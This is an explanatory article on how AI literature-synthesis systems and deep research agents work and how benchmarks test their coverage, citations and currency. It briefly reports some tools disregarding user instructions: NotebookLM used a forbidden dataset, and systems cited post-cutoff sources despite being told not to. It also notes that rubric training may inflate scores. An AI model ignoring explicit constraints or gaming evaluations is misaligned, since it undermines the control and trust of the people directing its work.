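# Can AI systems summarise the state of AI research? How to test it, and what the answer means for the pace of research

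## What research synthesis is and how AI systems do it

A research synthesis is an account of what a body of research shows, how its parts relate, where it conflicts and what is missing. Its forms include the review article, the survey and the meta-analysis, which pools the numbers from many similar studies into one estimate. People used to write all of these by hand, over weeks or months. AI systems now search the literature of a technical field, such as AI research, and return a report with citations in minutes.

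How far experts can rely on such a report affects the pace of AI research. Researchers choose their experiments by reading about what others have tried, which results hold up and which questions are still open. A reliable synthesis would shorten that reading, but with an unreliable one they would have to check it themselves or risk repeating experiments that someone has already run.

### Four jobs in one

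Research synthesis consists of four tasks: finding the papers, extracting what each one reports, relating them to one another, and judging what is settled or missing. A system can be good at one task and poor at another, so a single score for a whole report doesn't show which tasks the system did well.

Coverage measures how well a system finds relevant research. It is the share of the relevant papers or findings that a report includes. How much coverage readers need depends on their purpose. A newcomer wants the main strands and the most widely cited papers. Someone writing a systematic review needs complete coverage, because this kind of review sets out in advance which studies count and then tries to find every one. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *Are AI Tools Killing Review Articles?*, observes that most current literature tools aim to deliver a useful working set of papers quickly, and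 that exhaustive search is a different product.

Extraction means getting from each paper the method, the model and data used, and the numerical result. Language models are probably better at this than at other parts of synthesis. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* cites studies in which the models' accuracy on structured extraction approached that of human reviewers.

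Relating papers is harder, because it requires deciding whether they measured the same thing. A meta-analysis can pool results because the studies share techniques and set-up. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* points out that there may be no common scale when methods differ. The usual fallback is a prose review, which is difficult for others to replicate. Much of AI research has this problem, because two papers on the same training method often use different models, prompts and test sets.

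The fourth job is to judge which findings the field can build on, which it disputes, and what nobody has tried. Tay borrows a distinction from Galli and colleagues between descriptive reviews, which summarise and aggregate, and reflexive ones, which interpret a field and set its agenda. Tay objects to the common view that AI will make descriptive reviews easy to produce and leave reflexive ones to people. Tay argues that judgement starts before the first search, when someone has to decide what counts as relevant, and that this decision shapes everything the search returns.

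### Why AI research is a hard case

The obvious difficulty is the number of papers. AI researchers post most of their work on arXiv, a free server for preprints (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed). It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). These totals include physics, mathematics and other fields. Submissions to the AI category alone grew more than sixfold over the two years to September 2026, according to Avasthi (2026), who criticises arXiv's response to the growth.

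arXiv responded by capping submissions. Since October 1, 2026, each submitter may post two new papers a month and have three under consideration at once, and rejected papers count toward the cap. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI tools. The cap does not limit total submissions across the server. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that arXiv took in a record 42,152 papers in October.

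In an earlier rule change, in autumn 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Language models had made such papers quick to produce, and many of the new ones were, in arXiv's words as quoted by 404 Media, "little more than annotated bibliographies, with no substantial discussion of open research issues". So one of the first large effects of AI on research synthesis was to produce many bad syntheses. The rule also delays surveys by months while they go through peer review, which leaves both human readers and AI systems with fewer recent overviews to start from.

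An AI system that relies on preprints without checking them can repeat their errors. arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not referee them. By July 2026, according to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv was threatening to suspend authors for a year if they left unchecked model output, including invented references, in a paper.

AI companies announce many of their results in blog posts and in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. A journal version, if there is one, arrives late. For example, *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for synthesizing scientific literature, appeared as a preprint in November 2024 and in *Nature* fifteen months later, in February 2026. The comparison that made the headlines was with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. When the *Nature* version came out, the announcement from Ai2, one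 of the institutes behind the system, already pointed readers to successor systems (*Now in Nature*, 2026).

Such turnover is normal. *Idea2Prior* (2026) compared prices for research agents in October 2026, when OpenAI's documentation listed a shutdown date of July 23, 2026 for the two deep research models in the comparison. A synthesis can therefore cite a sound, published finding about "current" models and still give its reader a false idea of today's models.

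### Memory, retrieval and agents

The simplest system is a language model that answers using only what it learned in training. Its information stops at its training cut-off, and it has no source documents to cite. It tends to produce plausible titles when asked for references, but in tests by Asai and colleagues, most of the papers that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 named did not exist.

Retrieval-augmented generation puts a search in front of the writing. The system fetches passages from a document store, and the model writes from them. In symbols,

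$$y, C = G(x, R(x, D)),$$

where *x* is the question, *D* the store, *R* the retriever that selects passages, *G* the model that writes, *y* the answer and *C* its citations. Updating *D* brings in new papers without retraining *G*. But early systems of this type typically searched once, as *ITER* (2026) notes, so whatever that one search missed stayed missing.

A deep research agent plans its searches, reads sources over many steps and then writes a cited report. It runs in a loop until a stopping condition is met, as Yu (2026) describes in *Deep Research of Deep Research*. The model produces text, and if that text requests a tool, such as a search, the surrounding software runs the tool, appends the result to the model's input and calls the model again. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that commercial and open systems have converged on the same cycle of planning, retrieving, reading,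 updating and synthesizing.

The border between the last two types is blurry. *Deep Research Agents* (2025) distinguishes them by autonomy, meaning that an agent adjusts its plan as it goes. OpenScholar can search more than once, but it follows a fixed script, so by this definition it is retrieval-augmented generation with extra stages. The script also makes its stages easier to study separately.

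### OpenScholar, stage by stage

The process starts with a store of papers. OpenScholar's store holds 45 million open-access papers. The team split the main text of each into 250-word blocks and put the paper's title in front of every block, which gave 234 million passages. The store leaves out papers behind a paywall and anything newer than its last update, and no later step in the process reveals what is missing. The later version of the store runs to October 2024, but the one Asai and colleagues used for their main tests stops in January 2023, about eighteen months before experts wrote the computer science questions.

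The system retrieves text from three sources. The first is the store, where a small model called a bi-encoder has turned every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that puts texts of similar meaning close together. The bi-encoder also turns the question into a vector, and the system takes the 100 nearest passages. The second source is Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. The language model turns the question into keywords, and the system retrieves abstracts of the ten most cited papers for each keyword. The third is a web search restricted to academic sites, which adds at most ten more results.

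Each route misses different material. A relevant passage in unfamiliar vocabulary may be far from the question in vector space. A paper from last month has few citations, so it ranks low. A laboratory's blog post or system card is not on an academic site. The last two gaps are serious for a question about the state of AI research.

The system may now have a thousand passages. For a question that spans several papers, a second model, the reranker, chooses the ten that go to the writer. It reads the question and each passage together, which takes longer than comparing two vectors computed in advance but gives a better estimate of relevance. The system also admits at most three passages per paper and gives weight to citation counts. When the team tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, its answers improved as the number of passages rose from five to ten and got worse after that, although many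 more would have fit in its context window.

The reranker can drop the one passage that contradicts the others, or rank a famous paper above the one that corrected it. Experts who read the finished answers remarked that some cited papers were outdated, or less representative than others the system could have chosen.

The language model then drafts an answer and adds citations. The *two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline* paper lists three errors that can occur at this step: citing a study that does not exist, crediting a finding to the wrong source, and writing a summary that reflects the model's training data more than the retrieved papers. The last is the hardest to spot, since the sentence may be true and the citation real. Testers therefore distinguish between claim support, which is whether the cited source backs the sentence, and whether the sentence is true. The model can also report a result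 accurately but omit the condition it depended on, because a 250-word passage rarely includes the paper's limitations section.

In the next step, self-feedback, the same model writes up to three comments on its own draft, for instance that the answer covers only question-answering results and should add other tasks. If a comment points to missing content, the model also writes a new query, the system retrieves and reranks again, and the model revises the draft using the new passages. This can fix an omission that is evident from the draft, but it is less likely to fix one that the model doesn't recognise, because the model has the same gaps in knowledge when it reviews as when it writes. Revision can also make a draft worse. When the team used this loop to produce training data, the first draft was better than the final version about 20% of the time, because of over-editing or repetition.

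In the last step, the model checks the statements that need support and adds a citation where one is missing. Because it looks for this evidence after writing the sentence, it can cite a passage that is on the same topic but doesn't support the claim.

Asai and colleagues removed stages one at a time and rescored the answers to 100 computer science questions. Their correctness score is based mainly on a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Experts wrote the rubrics, and an AI judge (a language model that scores texts) applied them. The citation score combines citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentence, with citation recall, the share of sentences needing support that have it. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

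| Stage removed | Small model (8B): correctness | Small model (8B): citations | GPT-4o: correctness | GPT-4o: citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 47.9 | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Reranking | 49.6 | 28.2 | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| Self-feedback | 51.1 | 50.2 | 55.1 | 31.0 |
| Citation check | 49.3 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 30.6 |

Reranking contributed most to citation quality, as one would expect, since a model given poor passages has nothing good to cite. Self-feedback helped GPT-4o but did almost nothing for the small model, whose citation score rose slightly without it. GPT-4o gave more correct answers than the small model but supported them less well, an early sign that correctness and citation quality don't always improve together.

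None of the scores is high in absolute terms, though the team suspects its citation measure is too strict, because a neighbouring sentence often contains the missing reference. In pairwise comparisons, where a judge sees two anonymous texts on one topic and picks the better one, experts still chose the GPT-4o version over expert-written answers 70% of the time. The team, which was judging models from 2024, says such systems cannot fully automate synthesis, and Nature Asia's *Improving AI-guided reviews of scientific literature* (2026) repeats this view.

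### What a deep research agent adds, and what it costs

An agent chooses its steps instead of following a fixed script. *Deep Research* (2025) divides the work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. While exploring, an agent can read a whole source, whereas OpenScholar's writer receives only blocks of text. It can also use what it finds in one paper to form a query nobody would have written at the start. Agents commonly run more than 20 rounds of retrieval, according to *AgentIR* (2026).

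In a recent example, a team led from RMIT University in Melbourne entered seven systems in TREC, a long-running series of public evaluations of search technology (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026, *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*). The systems had to write cited reports of up to 1,024 words on 119 topics, using a fixed collection of about 563 million documents. The team's entry with the best coverage ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate call to the model first turns the request into a brief of up to eight requirements. The writing model then searches the collection. Each batch of passages remains available for only one turn, so the model has to save what it needs to an evidence ledger. For the top five hits, the software also fetches the passages immediately before and after, which restores some of the context lost when documents are split up. Once there is a draft, code flags sentences without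 a citation and a reviewing model comments. The writing model may then search again and revise, but the revised text is not reviewed again.

These new choices can introduce new errors. If the brief omits a requirement, the agent may never search for it. Tay, who collects failed queries from disappointed users of one such tool, finds that most are broad questions across disciplines whose subfields use different vocabularies. The tools interpret these questions narrowly and stay close to established terms. A misreading early in the search can misdirect every later query. The agent may also discard a passage that seems irrelevant in round three but is needed in round twenty. A final revision can introduce a mistake after the last check.

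Most of the cost of producing a report comes from the text the model takes in. Language models process text in tokens, units of a few characters each, and providers charge by the token. The four entries that Zendel and colleagues ran on GPT-5.6 Sol made 23 to 31 searches per report, took in 385,000 to 708,000 tokens (including repeated text, which costs less) and cost $1.57 to $2.82. The entry with the best coverage took in about 80 tokens for each token it produced. *Not Worth Another Token* (2026) also finds that processing search results dominates the budget in most of the methods it compares. In *Idea2Prior*, searching for papers and ranking them, without writing a report, used about 299,000 input tokens and 89,000 output tokens per task.

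OpenScholar with GPT-4o cost about five cents a question in 2024. The Sol agents cost about 31 to 56 times as much, though the task and prices were different. Other agents were cheaper than Sol. The RMIT team's entry using the open-weight model GLM-5 averaged 52 cents, and one using the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna averaged four cents, for shorter reports. Better retrieval can also save money. In *Rerank Before You Reason* (2026), adding a reranker improved what the agent found and lowered its total token cost.

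The extra reading may not be worth the time it takes. *MedProbeBench* (2026), a test of medical guideline writing, scored the best deep research agents at 0.576 to 0.631 and the best models with ordinary search at 0.527 to 0.529. The agents' largest advantage was in covering the expected claims, where they averaged 0.435 against 0.331. They were also slower, with two commercial agents taking 192 and 362 seconds per task, compared with 35 to 114 for the models with search.

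The RMIT team's development tests suggest that the choice of writing model matters more than the structure of the system around it. On 15 topics, replacing Sol with a smaller GPT-5.6 model lowered quality by 0.40 on a three-point scale, while ten of twelve structural changes moved it by 0.067 or less, equivalent to a one-point change on one topic. The exact figures deserve little weight because the sample is small and an AI judge graded it, but the gap is wide. The proprietary models scored lowest on citation quality, averaging 0.167 out of 2, even with planning and review stages.

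The dollar figures cover generating an AI-written report but not verification time, which is the time a researcher spends checking the report before relying on it. At a researcher's wage, a few minutes of checking can cost more than generating the report.

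## Choosing questions with recent answers and a standard to judge them by

To test such a system, an evaluator needs questions and a standard for judging its reports. Researchers usually publish the two together as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. The standard is harder to produce than the questions because there is no answer key. Two experts who review the same topic will write different reports, and both may be good.

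### Where the questions come from

Test questions can be based on what people already ask. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) started with 96,147 queries that users had typed into a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out the 44,019 that needed several rounds of searching and a written report, and sorted them into 22 subject areas. Experienced specialists then wrote 100 new tasks, spread across the subject areas in roughly the same proportions, half in Chinese and half in English. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took ideas for its 101 prompts from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming. Its largest categories are AI and history, but it also includes ordinary consumer questions.

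Questions about the state of a technical field are easier to get from the field's own surveys. *ResearchQA* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to read sections of published surveys and write questions that those sections answer, producing about 21,400 questions in 75 fields. One, from a 2024 survey, is how the frequency of terms in a model's training data affects its numerical reasoning when it is given only a few examples. Annotators with PhD-level training rated 96% of the questions they reviewed as at least slightly likely to reflect what a researcher would want to know.

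The model also discarded questions that experts might answer very differently. This makes scoring easier, but it probably removes many disputed questions, which a report on the state of a field has to address.

### What to compare a report with

The most direct standard is a survey that experts have already written on the same topic. *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026) takes published surveys, reconstructs the request that each one would answer, gives the AI system the papers that survey cites, and scores the system's text against checklists of facts and structure. Because the system starts with the right papers, a low score can't be due to poor search. But any survey reflects its authors' interests and page limit, and an equally good one might have used other papers.

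A rubric allows more variation, since a report can meet its points in any order and with any wording. Li and colleagues gave each question up to eight points, such as citing a particular paper, comparing two methods or describing a limitation. An AI judge scores the report from 0 to 4 on each point, and the average becomes a percentage. This method avoids the cost of hiring experts in 75 fields to write the 160,000 points. But only about 61% of the points come from the surveys. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rest from the question alone, so that part of the standard depends on what the model learned in training.

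Perplexity's deep research agent, the best system in Li and colleagues' tests, covered 75% of the points with answers of about 250 words. Without the length limit, its answers to a subset of the questions grew to about 1,400 words and covered 85%. Anyone comparing two systems therefore has to control the length of their reports.

People can also write the criteria themselves, as the OpenScholar team's experts did for its test set, ScholarQABench. Sharma and colleagues spent more than 2,800 hours of human work on 2,593 criteria. Each has a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for errors and irrelevant material, and the score is

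$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i},$$

where *w* is the weight and *m* is 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. A stricter version gives no partial credit.

Some of these criteria cover things that the prompt didn't request but an informed reader would expect. Missing these implicit requirements and failing to connect sources together made up 45–50% of all failures. The wording of the criteria also matters. When a language model expanded them, agreement between AI and human graders on one agent's reports fell from 0.76 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The "experts" had strong science or engineering backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but they weren't specialists in each topic. For a question at the edge of AI research, they could miss what a specialist would look for first.

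A single set of criteria may also be incomplete. *RubricAtlas* (2026) addresses this by pooling the requirements that recur across several expert reports of the same type.

DeepResearch Bench uses a whole report as its standard, and an AI system wrote that report. Du and colleagues had found that an AI judge gives nearly everything high marks when it reads reports one at a time. So their judge draws up criteria for the task, marks the new report and a reference report together, and computes

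$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{marks for the new report}}{\text{marks for the new report} + \text{marks for the reference}}.$$

A score of 50 means the new report and the reference are equally good, and 55 means the new report earned about 22% more marks. The scale is compressed at the top, so if the reference gets 80% of the available marks, a perfect report scores only 55.6. The score also can't show whether both reports missed the same important paper.

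Its successor, DeepResearch Bench II, replaces the AI-written reference with 9,430 criteria drawn from articles by human experts. In September 2026, Meituan's LongCat team ran its own agent and three commercial ones on both versions of DeepResearch Bench and on ResearchRubrics (*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, 2026). The last row of this table shows the best commercial agent from 2025 on each benchmark. The ResearchRubrics scores include no partial credit.

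| Agent and model | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 55.3 | 51.4 | 79.8 |
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.0 | 47.2 | 74.2 |
| Claude, Opus 5 | 53.4 | 48.2 | 72.9 |
| Gemini, 3.7 Flash | 50.2 | 46.7 | 64.9 |
| Best commercial agent from 2025 | 50.0 | 43.0 | 61.5 |

Agents have improved on all three, but how much depends heavily on the standard. The gain looks large on ResearchRubrics and small on the original DeepResearch Bench, where the compressed scale hides some of it. Human experts' articles are still a hard standard to meet. The best agent met 46% of the criteria on the part of DeepResearch Bench II that tests recall of information. Evaluators can also skip the written standard and ask experts to choose between whole reviews, as in LitReview Arena.

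### Renewing the tasks

All of these standards go out of date, and the alternative is to keep making new tasks from texts that have just appeared. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) takes new papers from arXiv, gives the system each abstract, and asks for a related-work section, the part of a paper that places it among earlier research. The system's section is judged against the one in the original paper. The first set had 63 computer science papers from April to June 2025, all accepted at conferences, and a second set from November 2025 had 200 papers from more than 75 subject areas. The pipeline builds the tasks automatically, so another team can make a set for its own dates and field.

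Even the best system overall, OpenAI's deep research agent, covered only 39% of the essential facts in the human-written sections and found only 19% of the important references. Search was only part of the problem, because when Patel and colleagues gave their own system all the important references, it still covered only 53% of the facts.

*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with Wikipedia. It uses 100 articles created between March and December 2025 that had passed Wikipedia's "Good Article" review, chosen for their many references and complex structure. An AI judge compares the writing in each agent's report with the article on 39 criteria and checks how many of the article's facts appear in the report. No agent covered more than 31% of the facts. On an article about parasitic ants, the agents got the general definitions right but missed exact figures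 such as gene counts. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also builds its tasks from Wikipedia, and its best agent reached 57% coverage.

However, a new text may describe old facts. Biologists knew about parasitic ants long before 2025, and a related-work section describes earlier research. Renewing the texts makes it unlikely that a model has memorised the standard, but it doesn't guarantee that the question has a recent answer.

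### When the answer is already in the training data

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions, or the text its standard comes from, were in a model's training data. A published survey could easily be in that data, since it is public and other papers quote it. The system may then repeat the survey's list of papers from memory, and an evaluator would mistake this for good searching.

ResearchQA shows that a test built on surveys may depend little on search. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 68.8% of the rubric points from memory and 68.5% with its built-in web search. Coverage fell to 59.9% when it was given passages the team had retrieved. Specialised research agents did better, but the best scored only about six points higher than Gemini did from memory. Gemini may have seen the surveys in training, or its training may have covered these fields well. Either way, scores on these questions are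 a poor measure of how well a system finds new work.

A system can also find the survey during the test. Li and colleagues removed the source surveys from the search results where they could, but they couldn't do this for commercial agents. Perplexity's agent cited the source survey in 21% of its answers and Claude with web search in 30%. This made little difference to the scores. Perplexity's coverage was one point higher in those answers, and Claude's was three points lower. DeepResearch Bench II is stricter and scores a criterion −1 if the supporting sentence cites the article that the criterion came from.

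Developers now train models on rubrics too. Mei, Gu and colleagues (*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) rewarded a small, 8-billion-parameter model for each rubric point its answers met. After training on 1,000 examples, the model scored 73.7 on ResearchQA, close to the best result of 2025, although the set-ups differed. Training may have raised the score partly by teaching the model what rubric points usually look like, so a high score on an established benchmark is weaker evidence than it used to be.

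### When the standard is out of date

The second fault is worse in a fast-moving field because it can make an outdated report score higher than a current one. If graders use a survey that lists the best methods as of 2024, a report that correctly describes the methods that replaced them will miss points.

Li and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling each system to use only sources from before the survey's publication. The systems often ignored the instruction, and about 30% of their citations were to later work. Answers that cited later work differed in coverage from the rest by only about 1.3 points on average, so the problem was minor in their data. But that average covers 75 fields, many of which change slowly, and the team had already removed questions with variable answers. The effect could well be larger for questions about the latest AI models. Blocking later sources is safer than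 asking a system not to use them.

DeepResearch Bench has a similar weakness. The LongCat team's evaluation in September 2026 still used reference reports that Gemini's agent had written in April 2025.

In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much such scoring penalises old information. They chose 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States, and produced three reports on each. One used information from December 2025, and the others simulated writers whose knowledge stopped in January 2025 and January 2024. Under DeepResearch Bench's method, the current reports scored 50.02 for comprehensiveness and those with the January 2025 cutoff scored 50.04, so being almost a year out of date did not lower the score.

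This happened because an out-of-date report could still meet the criteria. For TikTok, one criterion was whether the report gave the deadline for selling the American business, and an old report meets it by giving the old deadline. In Ben Avraham and colleagues' own method, an AI agent searches the web and then writes yes-or-no checks that contain the current facts, for example that TikTok's owner had signed a deal in mid-December 2025. On these checks, the three sets of reports scored 79, 45 and 22. Twenty questions is a small sample, and the agent can only check for facts that its search finds, but the difference is too large to be noise.

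### A test for currency

An evaluator can apply the same idea to AI research without building an agent, by fixing a date, choosing facts that changed shortly before it, and checking which version of each fact the reports give.

One example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He had been more optimistic than most forecasters, but had still expected models to reach only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

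Suppose that the evaluator fixes the date at October 1, 2026, and asks each system how good AI models are at advanced mathematics. The question shouldn't mention the figure or hint that it has changed. A report might then do one of the following:

- Give the 94% figure and its date, which is the correct answer.
- Give an earlier score with its date. This is out of date, but a careful reader can tell.
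- Give an earlier score as the present state of the art, which would mislead a reader who is choosing what to work on.
- Present 32% as a reasonable expectation for the end of the year. The citation could be perfectly accurate, because someone did forecast that.

A rubric based on an older survey could rank these answers in the wrong order. If the survey reported that models fail most FrontierMath problems, the third answer would earn the point and the first would not.

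A system may find one fact by luck, so the evaluator needs perhaps a few dozen, from different parts of the field, each with its old value, new value, date of change and source. Benchmark scores depend on which problems and settings the developers used, so the old and new values must refer to the same test. The list should include some facts that haven't changed, or a system could do well by always using the newest page it finds.

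Comparing each date of change with the model's training cut-off also helps. If the fact changed after the cut-off, the model can find the new value only by searching, and an old value in the report suggests that the model relied on memory despite the search results or that the search missed the update. Once the evaluator publishes the list, its answers may end up in training data, so the next round needs new facts.

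### Old, highly cited and retracted papers

A system can be out of date because of how it ranks papers. Citations take years to accumulate, so a ranking that rewards them, as OpenScholar's does, favours older work.

Scoring methods can have the same bias. One of the seven measures in DeepScholar-Bench, called document importance, is

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{median citations of the report's sources}}{\text{median citations of the human authors' sources}},\ 1\right).$$

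A report that relies on last month's papers will score close to zero on document importance, however relevant they are. This measure strongly affects the ranking because Patel and colleagues combine the seven scores in a geometric mean, so one very low score pulls down the total. OpenAI's agent came first with 0.31, ahead of the team's own system, which ran on GPT-4.1 and Gemini and scored 0.28. If document importance is left out, the scores calculated from the published figures are 0.36 for OpenAI's agent and 0.53 for the team's system. An evaluator interested in recent research should omit this measure, or at least report it separately.

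The same figures show no sign that AI systems overuse famous papers. OpenAI's agent scored 0.12 for document importance and every other system scored below 0.03, so their sources had been cited much less than those the human authors chose. But the team let the systems search only through arXiv's interface, so the scores are weak evidence of which papers the models themselves tend to choose. A fairer test would allow ordinary web search and compare the ages and citation counts of a report's sources with those of the sources in an expert's list for the same question and date.

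Retracted papers are a special case of outdated evidence. A journal may withdraw a paper, but the text often stays online and keeps its citations, so a ranking by citations can still put it near the top. A check of claim support would also miss the retraction, since the retracted text still supports the claim. None of the scoring methods above has a general check for retraction. To add one, an evaluator could choose topics on which a journal has retracted an influential paper, then record whether each report relies on that paper and whether it mentions the retraction. In AI research, the more common case is probably a preprint whose result later teams failed to reproduce. The preprint's page usually carries no notice of this, so the system has to find the later papers.

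## Measuring what the search missed

Once an evaluator has questions and a standard, the simplest thing to count is papers. Recall is the share of the relevant papers that a search found, so it is coverage applied to papers. Precision is the share of the papers found that are relevant. With *R* for the set of relevant papers and *F* for the set the system found,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|R \cap F|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|R \cap F|}{|F|}.$$

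Suppose a field has 100 relevant papers and a system returns 50, of which 40 are relevant. Its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.4. A longer list usually raises recall and lowers precision, so evaluators often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low.

Anyone can check the precision of this list by reading 50 papers, but recall depends on the 60 relevant papers that aren't on it. Omissions are harder to see than false claims or broken citations, because a report that leaves out an important paper reads just as well as one that includes it. Huang and colleagues point out that checking each claim against its source cannot penalise a report for what it never mentions.

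Evaluators can also fail to notice omissions. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared ways of sorting 1,131 records for a review. All four original workflows excluded 209 of the records, so nobody retrieved their full texts. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of the 209, and when the reviewers reconsidered those 13, they decided that two should have been read in full. These two could not be counted as misses in the study's recall figures, because nobody had established whether they were relevant.

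### A test against 102 known articles

Measuring recall properly requires a topic on which someone has already found nearly all the papers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had led a 2025 review that searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and two societies' journals for the exact phrase and found 102 peer-reviewed articles. Only 18 of them discuss the plume in any substance, and the rest mention it in passing.

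The team tested six tools in July and August 2026, all on entry-level paid plans, on four stages: finding the articles, interpreting each one, writing a synthesis and proposing future research. The search results cover five of the tools. The sixth, Google's NotebookLM, normally answers from documents the user uploads. The team excluded its search because it used the review's public dataset despite an instruction not to.

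| Tool | Model | Articles found | Recall | Found after library login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 41% | 82 (80%) |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 39% | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 16% | not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 15% | 79 (77%) |
| Claude, web research mode | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 7% | not tested |
| All five together | | 57 | 56% | |

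Codex reported 42 articles, all of them on the list of 102. A reader who checked every entry would have found no errors but would still have been missing 60 articles. Gemini's figure may be too low, because it reported 35 articles but named only 16.

Limited access caused much of the loss. Web of Science requires a subscription. Because it searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, it returned 11 results for the phrase, compared with 183 from Google Scholar. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, and Claude Code found none of the 11 articles there. Codex was able to access the site and found eight. The journal *Weather*, which published 35 of the 102 articles, offers those from before about 2005 only as scanned images, which a text search can't read.

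Al Kalbani then signed in to the university library and ran the two coding agents again with the same prompt. Codex went from 42 articles to 82 and Claude Code from 15 to 79. The login also got the agents past some websites that had blocked them, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the library's subscriptions.

For the other three stages, the team gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM all 102 articles, so a poor search could no longer cause poor results. Each tool filled in a database with one row per article. All three recognised all 18 substantial articles, but they also marked many of the 84 passing mentions as substantial (79% for Codex, 77% for NotebookLM and 40% for Claude Code). This gave them perfect recall but precision between 0.21 and 0.35. A review that relied on these labels would greatly overstate how much research exists on the plume. The tools were better at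 copying text. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code matched its article word for word, while NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101.

Each tool then wrote a synthesis on ten themes, and two experts scored the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written which. The experts were Schultz and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, who studies severe storms and had no part in the original review. Schultz's scores averaged 4.32 for Claude Code, 3.68 for NotebookLM and 3.34 for Codex. Anderson-Frey's averages were all between 2.78 and 2.92, with Codex slightly ahead. The two gave the same rating only 24% of the time, so the ranking of the tools means little. But both rated accuracy above insight for every tool, and Anderson-Frey called one answer "fine, but quite uninsightful".

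The prompt is partly to blame for this. It had strict rules against unsupported statements and no request for interpretation, so repeating the articles' claims was the safest way to comply. It also prohibited claiming a consensus that the sources didn't demonstrate, but NotebookLM still wrote of "absolute consensus". One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist. A citation check would have passed that sentence because several of the articles describe it the same way, but in the original 1968 definition the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer.

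Having all 102 articles didn't solve the problem of omissions either. Codex cited 27 and left out five of the 18 substantial ones, including four from 2020 or later. Claude Code cited all 18, but only by citing 79 articles in total, which leaves the reader to work out which ones matter.

The tools did somewhat better at proposing future research. NotebookLM repeated gaps that the articles had named. Codex and Claude Code also inferred gaps from what the literature lacked, and several of these were close to the published review's recommendations, such as tracing where the air comes from. All three included subjects broader than the plume. These results come from one topic, with one run of each tool and one prompt per task, so the large differences (such as 42 against 82) are more reliable than the small ones.

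### Papers lost in screening

Reviewers screen the papers a search finds to decide which to keep and read. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested five models on this task, using 16,248 articles about seven dangerous pathogens. The models were current in early 2026 and included GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Epidemiologists working with a group at Imperial College London had already decided which articles belonged in their reviews.

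Recall depended heavily on how the abstracts were screened. When the open model gpt-oss-120b screened the abstracts and then the full texts of the articles that remained, its recall was 0.81. When it skipped the abstracts and screened every article in full, recall rose to 0.89, but the work took 2.3 times as long and the cost of converting the PDFs to text rose from $37 to $303. Recall was highest, at 0.92, when people screened the abstracts and the model screened the full texts. This last figure overstates how well people screen abstracts, because recall was measured against their own decisions, and by that standard their screening could hardly miss anything.

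Low precision at this stage gives reviewers more to read, but they can throw out wrongly included papers later. They are unlikely to go back for a paper that the system dropped, so low recall leaves evidence out.

The models had more trouble with the next step, extracting the numbers, and none had an average F1 above 0.67 across the extracted fields. Six epidemiologists who reviewed the output of gpt-oss-120b noticed that it often failed to distinguish a paper's new findings from earlier work that the paper cited. The other tools made a similar mistake with passing mentions of the plume. Still, the workflow took 20 hours per pathogen, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human labour.

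Access limited this test as well. The 16,248 articles are 27% of the epidemiologists' collection, because the team used only what it could download freely. Performance was broadly similar on 1,004 closed articles that the team then fetched by hand, so the paywall mostly affected which papers reached the model.

### Counting findings instead of papers

A report can cite the right papers and still leave out most of their findings. DRBench Pro, which Huang and colleagues released in October 2026, therefore measures how much knowledge the report's text covers, regardless of its reference list.

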